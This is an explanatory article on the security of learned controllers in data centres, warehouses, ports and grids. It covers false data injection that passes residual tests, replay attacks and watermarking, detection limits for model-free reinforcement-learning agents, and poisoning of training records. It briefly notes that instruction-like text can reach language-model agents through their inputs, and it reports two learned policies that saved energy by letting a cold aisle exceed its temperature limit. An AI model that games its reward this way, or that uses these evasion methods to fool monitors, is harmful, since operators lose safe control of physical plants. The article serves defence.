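# Security of AI controllers that draw on many data sources in logistics and critical infrastructure

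## What an AI controller is and where its data come from

An AI controller is a system that learned its behaviour from data and that sets, or directly recommends, the actions of a physical or logistics process. It might set the fan speeds in a data centre, how long a traffic light stays green or the order in which cranes unload a ship. Such systems usually sit on top of operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines OT broadly as any programmable system that detects or causes a change in the physical world, including industrial control systems.

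Conventional automation mostly follows rules that an engineer wrote for a handful of sensors. A learned controller can take in dozens or hundreds of inputs, some of them from outside companies, and nobody has written down how it will respond to every combination. These properties produce the efficiency gains, but they also create a security problem, because a person who can falsify some of the inputs may be able to steer the physical process without breaking into the controller.

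### The control loop

Every controller, learned or not, repeats four steps. It first measures the process, receiving readings y from sensors and outside services. It then estimates the condition of the process, computing a state estimate x̂ from those readings and often from a model of the process. Next, it decides what to do, using a rule or policy π to turn the estimate into an action, u = π(x̂). Finally, it acts, for example by moving a valve or sending a truck an order. This changes the process, and the change shows up in the next readings.

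The estimating step is needed because sensors measure only part of the system's state. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory heating network whose storage tanks have three temperature sensors each. Hot water settles in layers, so the controller cannot determine exactly how much heat a tank holds from three readings.

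The residual is y − h(x̂), the difference between the sensor readings y and the readings h(x̂) that the state estimate x̂ implies. Many plants raise an alarm when it grows large. If an attacker adds a false amount a to the readings, the controller computes its estimate from y + a, although the process itself has not changed. The controller can then take the wrong action even if every later step works as designed.

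### Four ways learning enters the loop

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and reward. The designer writes a reward function r(s, a) that scores action a in state s, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The trials can take place in a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning there are no trials at all, only records of past operation. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took the offline route for the air-cooling units in server rooms, with this reward:

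r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(T_c − ρ_T)) − β₃ Σ o − β₄ Σ ln(1 + exp(T_l − ρ_L))

Here f is the fan speed of each unit (fan power grows with its cube), o is the opening of its cold-water valve, T_c is the reading of each sensor in the cold aisles between the server racks, and T_l is the temperature of the air leaving each unit. The ρ terms are temperature limits, the β terms are weights, and r₀ is a constant that keeps the reward positive. Each logarithm stays near zero while a temperature is well below its limit and rises almost linearly once the temperature exceeds it. The formula defines safety as sensor readings below these limits, and the policy has no other information about how hot the room is.

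A learned model can also forecast demand, arrivals or load for a conventional optimiser, which then finds the best plan for that forecast. Amazon uses such a model to forecast demand for hundreds of millions of products a day. The model combines sales history with weather patterns and holiday schedules, and its forecasts help the company decide where to place stock. If a forecast is wrong, even a provably correct optimiser can produce a poor plan, because it plans for conditions that will not occur.

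Control engineers sometimes skip the model and compute a controller directly from recorded data. Take a linear process x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) whose A and B nobody knows. Stack a run of recorded states in a matrix X₀, the actions taken in U₀, and the states one step later in X₁, so that X₁ = A X₀ + B U₀ (leaving noise aside). If the records are varied enough, meaning that X₀ stacked on U₀ has full row rank, then for any feedback rule u = Kx there is a matrix G with X₀G = I and U₀G = K. It follows that

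A + BK = A X₀G + B U₀G = X₁G,

and A + BK is precisely what governs the process once the rule is running. So the designer can look for a G that makes X₁G stable and read off K, never having known A or B. Every number in K comes out of the record, and a false record goes straight into the controller.

A loosely related kind of controller uses live measurements instead of stored ones. In warehouses that keep shelves packed in dense blocks, robots must first move any blocking shelves, either to another block or elsewhere in the same one. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that continuously adjusts the planner settings governing this choice, based on measured throughput. Throughput rose by 5.0% on average across different maps and fleet sizes, and by 8.4% when conditions kept changing.

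A language-model agent reads text, such as shift reports, alarms and messages from partners, and responds by calling software tools that query a database, change a schedule or, in the extreme case, change a machine's settings. An example from logistics is Project Eluna, which *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presents as an agentic model that helps warehouse operators make decisions. Because the input to such an agent is prose, the channel that carries information can also carry something that looks like an instruction.

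### An invented container terminal and its five feeds

In a hypothetical container terminal, an AI planner decides every few minutes which crane lifts which container and which truck waits underneath. A feed is one stream of data that reaches the controller, and this planner has five. Crane sensors report position and load in signed messages over the terminal's own network. Satellite receivers give the trucks' positions. Approaching ships broadcast their positions by radio, haulage firms send bookings for the containers they plan to collect, and a weather service sends wind and rain forecasts.

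Only the crane sensors are a protected feed, meaning that its source and content are secure enough to assume, in the assurance case, that nobody has altered it. (An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use.) The other four feeds are unprotected because an outsider or a compromised supplier could alter them. A weather feed may be accurate every day for ten years and still be unprotected, because the distinction depends on what can be assumed in a safety argument, not on whether anyone is tampering. A digital signature alone does not make a feed protected, because it shows only who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. If someone miscalibrates a crane's load sensor, it will send wrong weights with valid signatures.

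Operators seldom protect everything, mostly for non-technical reasons. In a February 2026 statement quoted by MeriTalk, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for over two decades, yet many operators still run older ones without basic authentication or integrity checks. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) describes CISA's interviews with owners and operators about what motivates them to secure their communications and what hinders them.

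Cost is one reason secure protocols for operational technology (OT) are slow to spread. An operator can replace old components, or keep them and "wrap" their traffic in a gateway that authenticates it between network segments. Wrapping helps, but Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* notes that it doesn't protect communications beyond the gateway's coverage. The article also names fear of losing availability as a major obstacle. In some plants, a failed update stops production. CISA's guide for buyers, *Secure by Demand* (2025), adds that products are commonly sold with weak authentication, insecure default settings and legacy protocols, which make them difficult and costly for owners to defend.

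Data from outside suppliers are harder to secure than data from old equipment. The terminal can replace its own radios if it finds the money, but it cannot make every passing ship digitally sign its broadcasts, and it has no say in the design of satellite signals. It could require hauliers by contract to sign their bookings, although smaller firms may lack the software and have little reason to buy it.

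### Where someone can alter the data

Between the physical world and the finished controller there are six places where false data can get in:

- The physical signal: the sensor works properly, but somebody has falsified what it senses, as with a fake positioning signal.
- The device: an intruder or a dishonest insider changes the sensor, its software or its calibration.
- The network link: an intruder impersonates a device or changes a message on its way.
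- The outside supplier: the weather service or haulier sends false data, knowingly or because someone has broken into its systems.
- The stored record: someone edits the database of past readings and orders.
- The training process: someone tampers with the labels, simulator, reward function or code that turns records into a controller.

False data injection means altering measurements while the controller is running. At the terminal, for example, an attacker could broadcast a false ship position, causing the planner to move cranes to a berth where no ship is due. When the broadcast stops, the planner has correct position data again, but the cranes are still in the wrong place. Attackers usually inject false data through the physical signal, the device, the link or the supplier.

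Data poisoning means altering the stored records that engineers use to train or design the controller. If an intruder edits last year's bookings, nothing changes at the terminal today, but a planner that learns from those bookings next spring may send trucks to the wrong stack under certain conditions. An alarm that checks for false readings would not catch this, because every live feed is accurate. The error lasts until somebody notices it and retrains the planner on clean records.

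An attack on live data can also corrupt training data, because sites store their live readings and later train models on them. For example, a false position broadcast in March can become a training record in June. A defender who detects an injection and restores normal operation therefore still has to remove the false readings from the archive.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, a hierarchy from field devices at the bottom to business networks at the top. The examples of AI use in the table come from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which mixes established and potential uses.

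| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data for training models or for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs, small industrial computers that run one machine or process) and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
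| 2: local supervisory | Control-room software and operator screens | Finding early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems and historians (databases of past readings) | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Business IT | Language models and agents for workflows; joint analysis of plant and IT data |

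Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. The models take action in very few of the uses in the right-hand column. Within the plant, they only detect, predict or recommend, except when they balance loads or maintain a safe state at level 1.

The invented terminal fits the hierarchy awkwardly. The crane's PLC belongs at level 1 and the planner at level 3, but bookings arrive through the business network above level 3, and satellite positions and forecasts come from outside the company. Standard security practice is to guard the boundaries between levels, but a planner that turns a haulier's message into a crane order is designed to carry an outsider's data down across those boundaries.

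### Learned controllers running today

The best-documented case of a learned controller acting alone in a commercial facility is probably Zhan and colleagues' trial in a large Chinese data centre between January and December 2024. Their controller read about 80 values from a server room every two to five minutes and directly set the fan speed and valve opening of each cooling unit, 22 settings for a room with 11 units. The data centre's operator cautiously expanded its control from 4 of the 11 units to 6, and then to all of them. Over 2,000 hours in two rooms, the ratio of cooling energy to server energy was 14 to 21% lower than under the conventional controllers, which regulate each unit separately using its own sensor feedback, and temperatures stayed within their limits.

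The comparisons behind those savings are imperfect. The figures for four units compare short daytime periods a few days apart in May, with similar server loads. The 20% and 21% figures for full control compare runs of one to just over two days in late October and November with the same May baseline. The measure also excludes the chillers that supply cold water to the units in the room. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, so higher energy use at the chillers may have offset some of the saving. Two back-to-back 14-day runs in June and July are better evidence, and the policy also did better there at every level of server load.

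The safety record is impressive for ordinary operation, with nobody attacking the feeds. It is also based on readings from the same cold-aisle sensors that the policy uses. Zhan and colleagues tried several rival methods on a small test installation with 22 servers and one cooling unit, and two of the learned methods saved energy by letting the cold aisle exceed its limit.

*Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that set the cooling valve of one 23-square-metre office in Switzerland during July and August 2023. It needed sensors only for indoor and outdoor temperature, sunlight and occupancy. It controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. In simulation, the same approach had also cut energy use by 15 to 50% against rule-based control, but these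 savings did not appear in the real office.

The gap between simulation and reality was wider in the factory heating network studied by Lademann and colleagues. They trained a policy in a calibrated simulator to switch two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store every three minutes. The policy acts on its own within limits. If the temperature of the buffer tank leaves its permitted range, the PLC restores rule-based control. This is an example of a fallback, which is conventional automation or manual operation that takes over from the AI controller. Over 90 simulated days, the policy cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over three real days, its costs were slightly higher than those of the rules (8.6 against 8.3 cents), and the average shortfall in supply temperature was 3.5 degrees against 1.1. The trial was short and the starting conditions differed,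 so the exact figures are not reliable, but the simulated advantage clearly did not carry over. Lademann and colleagues add that very few studies have used reinforcement learning on a real industrial energy system.

This controller also takes electricity prices from an outside market. The policies in the Chinese data centre and the Swiss office used readings taken on site. A planner that combines many outside sources, like the one at the invented terminal, therefore relies more on outside data than the systems with the best published records do.

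Warehouses have far larger fleets, but the evidence is much weaker. In mid-2025 Amazon had one million robots at more than 300 sites. It announced DeepFleet, a model to coordinate their movement, and promised a 10% improvement in travel time. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported the 10% as an estimate. Durham, writing for the company in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, says the model can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, with a 10% gain in efficiency.

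The technical paper that followed in August, Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025), measures how well the models predict robot movements and does not test the 10% claim. The models forecast movements 60 seconds ahead on seven warehouse floors, over seven days that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The best model came within 3.4% of the true amount of congestion delay. The paper presents routing and rescheduling as intended applications. DeepFleet may well be steering robots by now, but the public evidence for the 10% is the company's own statement.

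*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) describes another warehouse system, which controls the flow of parcels through the stage that scans and labels them. Too fast a flow overwhelms the conveyors downstream. The learned policy scored 22.97% higher on long-term reward and throttled the flow for about 3% less time, but these figures are estimates computed from recorded data. Its algorithm, conservative Q-learning, was one of the two that overheated the cold aisle in Zhan and colleagues' test installation. Parcel handling differs from server cooling, so the comparison is limited, but it is still a reason to wait for a live run before relying on the estimates.

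Amazon's Project Eluna only advises. Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robotic arms, alongside Eluna in October 2025, but Blue Jay was out of operational use by February 2026, according to an update on Greenawalt's article. A new version of the mobile robot Proteus will take plain-language instructions and work out priority, route and timing for itself. It is due in Europe in the first half of 2027, according to Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

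Learned traffic signal control has mostly been tested in simulation. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated a real corridor with seven junctions and compared its learned policy with the signal timings in use there. Travel time was about the same in the busy afternoon direction, which the existing timings favour, and 24% shorter in the other. This is a fairer test than most, because researchers often compare their policies with fixed timings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) criticises that practice because most real junctions adjust to the vehicles they detect. It also reports that several obstacles remain before learned control is ready for the street.

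No learned controller at a port or on a power grid seems to have a public record like the Chinese data centre's, which includes dates, a baseline and a count of violations. CISA mentions that equipment vendors now build models for predicting grid frequency into their devices. Operators use the predictions to help them decide what to switch.

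## Proofs about false measurements during operation

Most plants have more sensors than they need, and operators use the extra ones to check the sensors against one another. If one reading disagrees with what the others imply, software can flag it. Control theorists have worked out when this check catches a deliberately false measurement and when it cannot. A proof covers every attack that satisfies its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it applies to a real plant only if the plant satisfies those assumptions too.

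### State estimation and the residual test

The standard example is the power grid. A control centre collects m meter readings, such as the power flowing along each line, and from them computes n quantities that describe the condition of the grid, where m is usually larger than n. Engineers often use a linear approximation called the DC power flow model, in which the readings z depend on the state x as

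z = Hx + e.

Here e is measurement error, and each row of the matrix H gives what one meter would read in a given state. H follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre then computes the state that fits the readings best, by weighted least squares:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W gives accurate meters more weight. The software raises an alarm if the length of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ. When the meter errors are independent, normally distributed and scaled to the same size, the squared length follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Engineers can therefore set τ to produce whatever rate of false alarms they are willing to accept.

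A small water network shows how the test works. Two branch pipes join into a main, and each of the three pipes has one meter, all equally accurate. The true flows are 10 and 5 in the branches, which add up to 15 in the main. The state consists of the two branch flows, so the rows of H are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the branch meters and (1, 1) for the main meter.

Suppose someone falsifies the first meter, so that the readings are 12, 5 and 15. The branch readings now add up to 17, but the main meter reads 15. Least squares spreads this discrepancy of 2 evenly over the three meters and estimates flows of 11.33, 4.33 and 15.67. Each reading is 0.67 away from its estimate, which gives a residual of about 1.15. If the meters normally agree to within a few tenths, the alarm will sound.

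If the attacker also changes the meter on the main, so that the readings are 12, 5 and 17, the residual is zero. Untampered meters would send the same readings if 12 units were flowing in the first branch.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. If the false amounts added to the readings have the form Hc for some vector c, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

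(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The residual is the same as before the attack. In the water network, c is (2, 0) and Hc is (2, 0, 2). The attacker can choose any c, and so can make the error in the estimate arbitrarily large.

A more sophisticated alarm doesn't help if it uses only the residual. Power engineers already had methods for finding several related bad readings at once, but Liu and colleagues point out that all of these methods used the same residual test to decide whether anything was wrong. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists six detectors from the later literature. Some add up residuals over time, and one compares their distribution with the normal one. An attack that leaves every residual unchanged doesn't change the result of any of the six.

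Liu and colleagues also ran simulations on standard test grids. In the largest, with 1,122 meters, an attacker could in most cases put a chosen error into one state variable by altering only 10 meters. The number is small because each part of a grid directly affects only a few nearby meters.

### Which feeds to protect

If the operator of the water network protects only the meter on the main, an attacker can still make the readings 12, 3 and 15. The branch readings add up to 15, so the residual is zero, and the controller acts as if two units of flow had moved from one branch to the other. If the operator protects the main and one branch, any change to the other branch's reading is detectable, because a change of size δ gives a residual of δ/√3. A change of 2 gives 1.15, as before.

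Security depends on which meters the operator protects as well as how many. In this network, protecting any two meters is enough, but this changes if a fourth meter is added, also on the first branch. If the operator protects the two meters on the first branch, an attacker can add 2 to the readings for the second branch and the main. The readings are then 10, 10, 7 and 17, which are consistent with each other. If the operator instead protects one meter on the first branch and the one on the main, the attacker cannot produce consistent false readings, because the two protected readings determine the flow in both branches.

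To rule out undetected falsifications, the protected meters must be able to determine the state on their own. Such a falsification Hc must leave every protected reading unchanged, and a nonzero c with this property exists exactly when the protected rows of H have rank less than n. At least n meters must therefore be protected, and n of their rows in H must be linearly independent. In a longer journal version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) prove the matching result for attackers: anyone who can alter more than m − n meters can always find a falsification that leaves the residual unchanged.

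Even with a well-chosen set of protected meters, an attacker can introduce small errors undetected, because the alarm threshold has to be above zero to allow for normal measurement error. With a threshold of 0.5 and otherwise perfect meters, an attacker could shift the unprotected branch by almost 0.87 without an alarm. The 2011 version extends the analysis to attacks that use this tolerance.

At the invented container terminal, the crane readings contain no information about a ship that is still at sea. An attacker can therefore falsify the ship's position without contradicting those readings, even if the terminal protects every crane sensor.

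### Correcting false readings

An alarm alerts the operator to a problem, but the controller still needs a usable estimate. When the water meters read 12, 5 and 15, either the first or the second may be 2 too high, or the main meter may be 2 too low. All three explanations involve one false meter and fit the data equally well, so it is impossible to calculate which is correct.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how much redundancy correction requires. They take a linear process x(t+1) = Ax(t) with readings y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t), where A and C are known and there is no noise. The attacker controls up to q sensors, and the defender doesn't know which. The false amounts e(t) on those sensors can be of any size and follow any pattern. The defender can recover the true state from T rounds of readings,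 whatever the attacker sends, if and only if

|supp(Cd) ∪ supp(CAd) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹d)| > 2q for every d ≠ 0,

where T in the exponent is the number of rounds. The vector d is the difference between two possible starting states, and supp lists the sensors whose readings would differ between them. The left-hand side therefore counts the sensors that would show the difference at least once during the T rounds. Put another way, the operator must be able to remove any 2q sensors and still determine the state from the rest.

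The factor of two comes from a tie. Suppose that only 2q sensors have readings that differ between state A and state B. If the true state is A, the attacker can make q of those sensors report B. If the true state is B, the attacker can make the other q report A. The control centre receives the same data in both cases, with q sensors indicating each state, so it cannot determine which state is true. One more uncorrupted sensor would give the true state a majority.

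Detecting false measurements takes less redundancy than correcting them. The state only has to remain observable after any q sensors are removed. Three water meters are therefore enough to detect a single false one, but not to correct it. Correction would take five meters of the same kinds, for example two on each branch and one on the main. Four are too few because, wherever the fourth is placed, some change in the flows shows on only two of them.

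Observing for more rounds can partly replace extra sensors. A sensor counts toward the condition even if it shows the difference only after several rounds, so a downstream temperature probe can help check an upstream one if the heat reaches the downstream probe within the T rounds.

Trying every combination of sensors to find the false ones soon becomes impractical, since five false sensors among 100 can form about 75 million possible sets. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster algorithm based on compressed sensing, a family of methods for recovering signals in which most entries are zero. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) addresses the same problem with noisy measurements, where an attacker can hide small errors among the natural ones.

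Fawzi and colleagues also prove that estimation and control can be designed separately. If any rule based on the readings can stabilise the process despite the attack, the defender can also recover the state despite it. A designer can therefore build a resilient estimator first and feed its estimate to an ordinary feedback rule. In their noise-free setting, the corrected estimate equals the true state, so a learned policy that receives it would act as if there were no attack. A policy that takes raw readings would need a resilient estimator added before it to get the same benefit.

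The main practical difficulty is choosing q. In the theorem, q is the number of corrupted sensors, but one break-in can corrupt many at once. If a dozen sensors send their data through the same gateway, an intruder in that gateway controls all twelve, and q has to be at least 12. The invented terminal fails the test even for q = 1, because only one feed reports where an approaching ship is. To correct a single false source, the terminal would need two more independent ones, perhaps a shore radar and reports from harbour pilots.

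### Replayed readings and watermarks

An attacker who doesn't know H can also pass the residual test by recording readings while the plant runs normally and replaying them during the attack. The Stuxnet worm did this in Iran with a 21-second loop of sensor values, according to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016). Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli note in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (2014) that old readings from a plant in steady state are statistically correct, so they can get past traditional detectors.

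Consider a process with a single state that the sensor measures exactly:

x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k) + w(k),

where w is a random disturbance with variance σ². The defender predicts each reading from the previous reading and the command u. What remains after subtracting the prediction is the residual, normally w. During a replay, the controller receives old readings and responds to them as it did the first time. The commands and predictions are therefore the same as before, and the residual is the old disturbance, which looks perfectly normal.

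When the sensors measure only part of the state, the detector also keeps a running estimate, which may not match the old readings when the replay begins. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) shows that the effect of this mismatch depends on a matrix that combines the process with the settings of the controller and the estimator. The mismatch grows until it triggers the alarm if the matrix is unstable, but shrinks toward zero if the matrix is stable, which makes the chi-square test useless against replay.

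In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small secret random signal Δu, called a watermark, to every command to defend against replays. The real process responds to the current watermark, but replayed readings contain the response to an old one, Δu′. In the simple example, the residual during a replay becomes w′ + b(Δu′ − Δu), where w′ is the old disturbance. If the watermark has variance s², the variance of the residual rises from σ² to σ² + 2b²s². In a server room, the watermark might be small random changes in fan speed, and the defender would check whether the temperatures follow them.

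The watermark also disturbs the real process. With b = 1, σ = 1 and s = 0.5, a replay raises the variance of the residual by 50%, but under a linear feedback rule the watermark raises the variance of the process itself by 25%, even when there is no attack. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the choice of signal as an optimisation problem that balances detection against loss of control performance. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) proposes adding a randomly delayed copy of the state estimate instead of independent noise. This design may do better on both detection and control performance, but its analysis is much more complicated.

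The defence depends on keeping the watermark secret. In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar have the actuator add the random signal, so that a dishonest sensor doesn't know its values. For a linear process with one input and one output, they show that such a sensor cannot introduce significant distortion without being detected. An attacker who could read the watermark and knew the process well could include the expected response to it in the false readings.

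Attackers who can change both the commands and the readings are a harder problem. They can add their own command to the real one, work out its effect on the sensors and subtract that effect from the readings. Anand and colleagues describe such covert attacks as provably undetectable if the attacker knows the whole system. A watermark on the commands doesn't help in a linear system, because the readings still contain the plant's response to it.

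The simple replay calculation does not depend on how the controller chooses its commands, so a watermark should also work with a learned policy, as long as the policy always gives the same command for the same readings. But the defender needs a model of the process to predict the next reading, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning may not have one.

### A learned controller without a model

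*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) examines whether such a controller can detect an attack using only what it learned during training. In the paper's set-up, the controller, called the agent, first learns from t_a steps of experience. An adversary listens for t_b steps and builds a model of the plant. The adversary then cuts the agent off from the plant, feeds it false states generated from that model and steers the real plant towards disaster.

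The agent has learned a Q-function. Q(x, u) is the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action u in state x and acts as well as possible afterwards. V(x) is the highest Q value available in state x. If these values are correct, they satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(x, u) = E[r + γV(x′)],

where r is the immediate reward, x′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. In words, the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, on average.

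The detector checks whether the incoming data still satisfy this equation. At every step it computes the deviation

d = Q̂(x, u) − r − γV̂(x′)

from the learned values Q̂ and V̂. It averages the deviations separately for each pair of state and action, discards pairs that have come up too rarely, and raises an alarm if the largest remaining average exceeds (1 + γ)ε̄ in size. Here ε̄ is an upper bound on the error in the learned Q values.

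That threshold covers the agent's own mistakes. Without an attack, random noise averages out, and only errors in the learned values are left. Q̂(x, u) can be wrong by up to ε̄, and the value of the next state adds at most γε̄. During an attack there is a further term, because the adversary's model gives slightly wrong probabilities for what happens next. Rani and Franceschetti write Φ_min for the smallest effect of those errors on expected value, over all pairs of state and action. They prove that their detector can guarantee detection without false alarms if and only if

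Φ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε̄.

This condition is called an information advantage because the agent's information about its environment must be better than the adversary's. With a discount factor of 0.4 and Q values accurate to within 0.1, the alarm threshold is 0.14, and the adversary's errors must shift the expected value by more than 0.28 everywhere.

The detector responds only to errors that affect value. If an invented sequence of states leads to the same rewards as the real one, the averages will look normal even if the adversary's model is badly wrong. For a cooling controller, a false reading of 21 degrees instead of 23 might barely change its values if both are well below the limit. But the condition for the guarantee is stricter than detecting a typical attack would require. Because Φ_min is a minimum, the guarantee disappears if the adversary's model is exactly right for one state-action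 pair. The detector uses the largest average, so it may still catch the attack through another pair.

The result on learning time follows from how fast each side's errors shrink. The effect of the adversary's errors falls in proportion to 1/√t_b. The agent's error in its Q values falls in proportion to 1/√t_a. To keep its advantage, the agent therefore needs a learning time proportional to the adversary's, and if the adversary listens twice as long, the agent must train about twice as long. The full expression is

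t_a = Θ(t_b (1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³),

where Θ means "grows in proportion to", leaving out constant factors.

The required training time depends heavily on the discount factor γ. The expression multiplying t_b is about 9 when γ is 0.4 and about 3,600 when γ is 0.9. A controller that acts every five minutes and has to plan several hours ahead needs a discount factor even closer to 1. The required training time is still proportional to the adversary's listening time, but could be far too long in practice.

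Rani and Franceschetti tested the detector on a random walk with 11 positions and three actions, using a discount factor of 0.4. In one demonstration, the agent trained for 5,000 steps and the adversary for 1,000, and the detector caught the attack. They also ran 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times. The boundary between likely and unlikely detection was close to a straight line, as the theory predicts. This is a reasonable check of the mathematics, but controllers in real plants have many continuous readings, a case Rani and Franceschetti leave to future work.

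The paper also claims that no detector could need less than this proportional learning time. This claim is weaker than the others because its proof assumes that reliable detection requires the information advantage, which is the condition for the paper's own detector. A detector that also uses a physical model, for example, might not need it.

In practice the adversary may have more time than the agent. Operators often train a controller once and then stop updating its policy, while an undetected intruder can keep listening for months. The agent would eventually lose its advantage. The operator could keep training the controller on live data, but then false readings could end up in its training records.

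### Testing the assumptions

Many of these attacks require a lot of knowledge and access, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2011 version. A grid's configuration changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, its current configuration is normally available only in control centres, and many meters are in guarded substations. Some later attacks require less prior knowledge. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) describes an attack that doesn't need the electrical parameters of the lines, and the adversary in Rani and Franceschetti's model starts with no knowledge and learns by listening.

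Anand and colleagues defend the assumption of an all-knowing attacker as a "useful worst-case benchmark". This is a good reason to use the assumption in proofs that a defence works, because a defence that stops the strongest attacker also stops weaker ones with the same access. It is a less convincing reason in proofs that an attack succeeds, since a real attacker may know too little to carry it out. The assumption therefore strengthens the redundancy condition of Fawzi and colleagues. The result of Liu and colleagues is best read as a reason not to rely on the residual test alone.

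Liu and colleagues also mention that people usually take part in control decisions, and that experienced operators may notice something odd even when the residual is normal. This was a fair point for the grids of 2011, but it is weaker for an AI controller that acts by itself every few minutes, because the controller may act on an estimate that nobody has looked at.

The blind spot does not depend on the linear model, which is also often criticised. Whatever the function h in z = h(x), the residual test cannot detect false readings that exactly match those some other possible state would produce. Real power flows are nonlinear, and Liu and colleagues concede that attacks based on the linear approximation may have limited effect on large grids. However, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, confirm the problem for the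 nonlinear AC model and conclude that operators need other defences alongside consistency checks.

Linearity matters more for the defences. The proofs of the correction result and the watermark guarantees rely on it, so these results may not hold for a plant with saturating valves, switching pumps or traffic jams. Most of them also assume that the defender knows the process. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes that assumption with a procedure that learns the best watermark while the system is running, although it converges to that watermark only as the amount of data grows without limit.

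Rani and Franceschetti's guarantee also holds only as the record of the attack grows without bound, and it gives no deadline for the alarm. They extend it to adversaries who attack only a fraction ν of the time, where the condition becomes νΦ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε̄. If the adversary attacks a tenth of the time, the agent's error must be ten times smaller, which takes about 100 times as much training. A single hour-long attack makes up a vanishing fraction of an endless record, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, even though an hour may be enough to damage a machine.

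*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) addresses this weakness for linear systems. It presents a test that compares each reading with a weighted average of the few readings before it, and proves limits on the test's errors after a finite number of steps. False alarms are rare when attackers act intermittently, and missed attacks are rare when the false signal is strong enough. In simulations, the test performed about as well as an established optimal test. It works without knowledge of the attacker's strategy or the exact distribution of the noise, but it uses a matrix describing how the process behaves under its controller. This matrix exists when the feedback rule is linear, but generally not when the controller is a neural network policy, so the finite-time guarantee doesn't directly apply to such policies.

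## Proofs about falsified training records

Control theorists have also proved results about data poisoning, where an adversary alters the records engineers use to compute a controller. Most of these proofs are recent and concern linear plants.

### Controllers computed from records

Engineers can use records to fit a model of the plant and then design a controller for that model, or they can compute the controller directly from the records, which they call direct data-driven control. The feedback rule K in the first section, computed from recorded states and actions, is one example. Another prominent method, data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), keeps the records and uses them to plan at every step.

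DeePC relies on the fact that scaling and adding trajectories of a linear plant gives another possible trajectory. Suppose a water tank's records contain one stretch in which the pump was off and the level stayed at 10 cm, and another in which the pump delivered 2 units and the level rose from 10 to 14 cm. Adding half of each gives a stretch that never happened but could have, in which the pump delivers 1 unit and the level rises from 10 to 12 cm.

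In general, the controller cuts the records into overlapping stretches, each with an earlier and a later part, and looks for weights g that satisfy

U_p g = u_p,  Y_p g = y_p,  U_f g = u_f,  Y_f g = y_f.

Each column of U_p and Y_p holds the commands and readings, respectively, from the earlier part of one recorded stretch, and U_f and Y_f hold those from the later part. The vectors u_p and y_p are the commands and readings of the last few steps, so the first two equations match the records to the present situation. The other two give the readings y_f that would follow from planned commands u_f. The controller picks the plan that minimizes its objective function within its limits, carries out the first part, then plans again. If the plant is linear and free of noise and the recorded commands varied enough, the result is the same as planning with an exact model.

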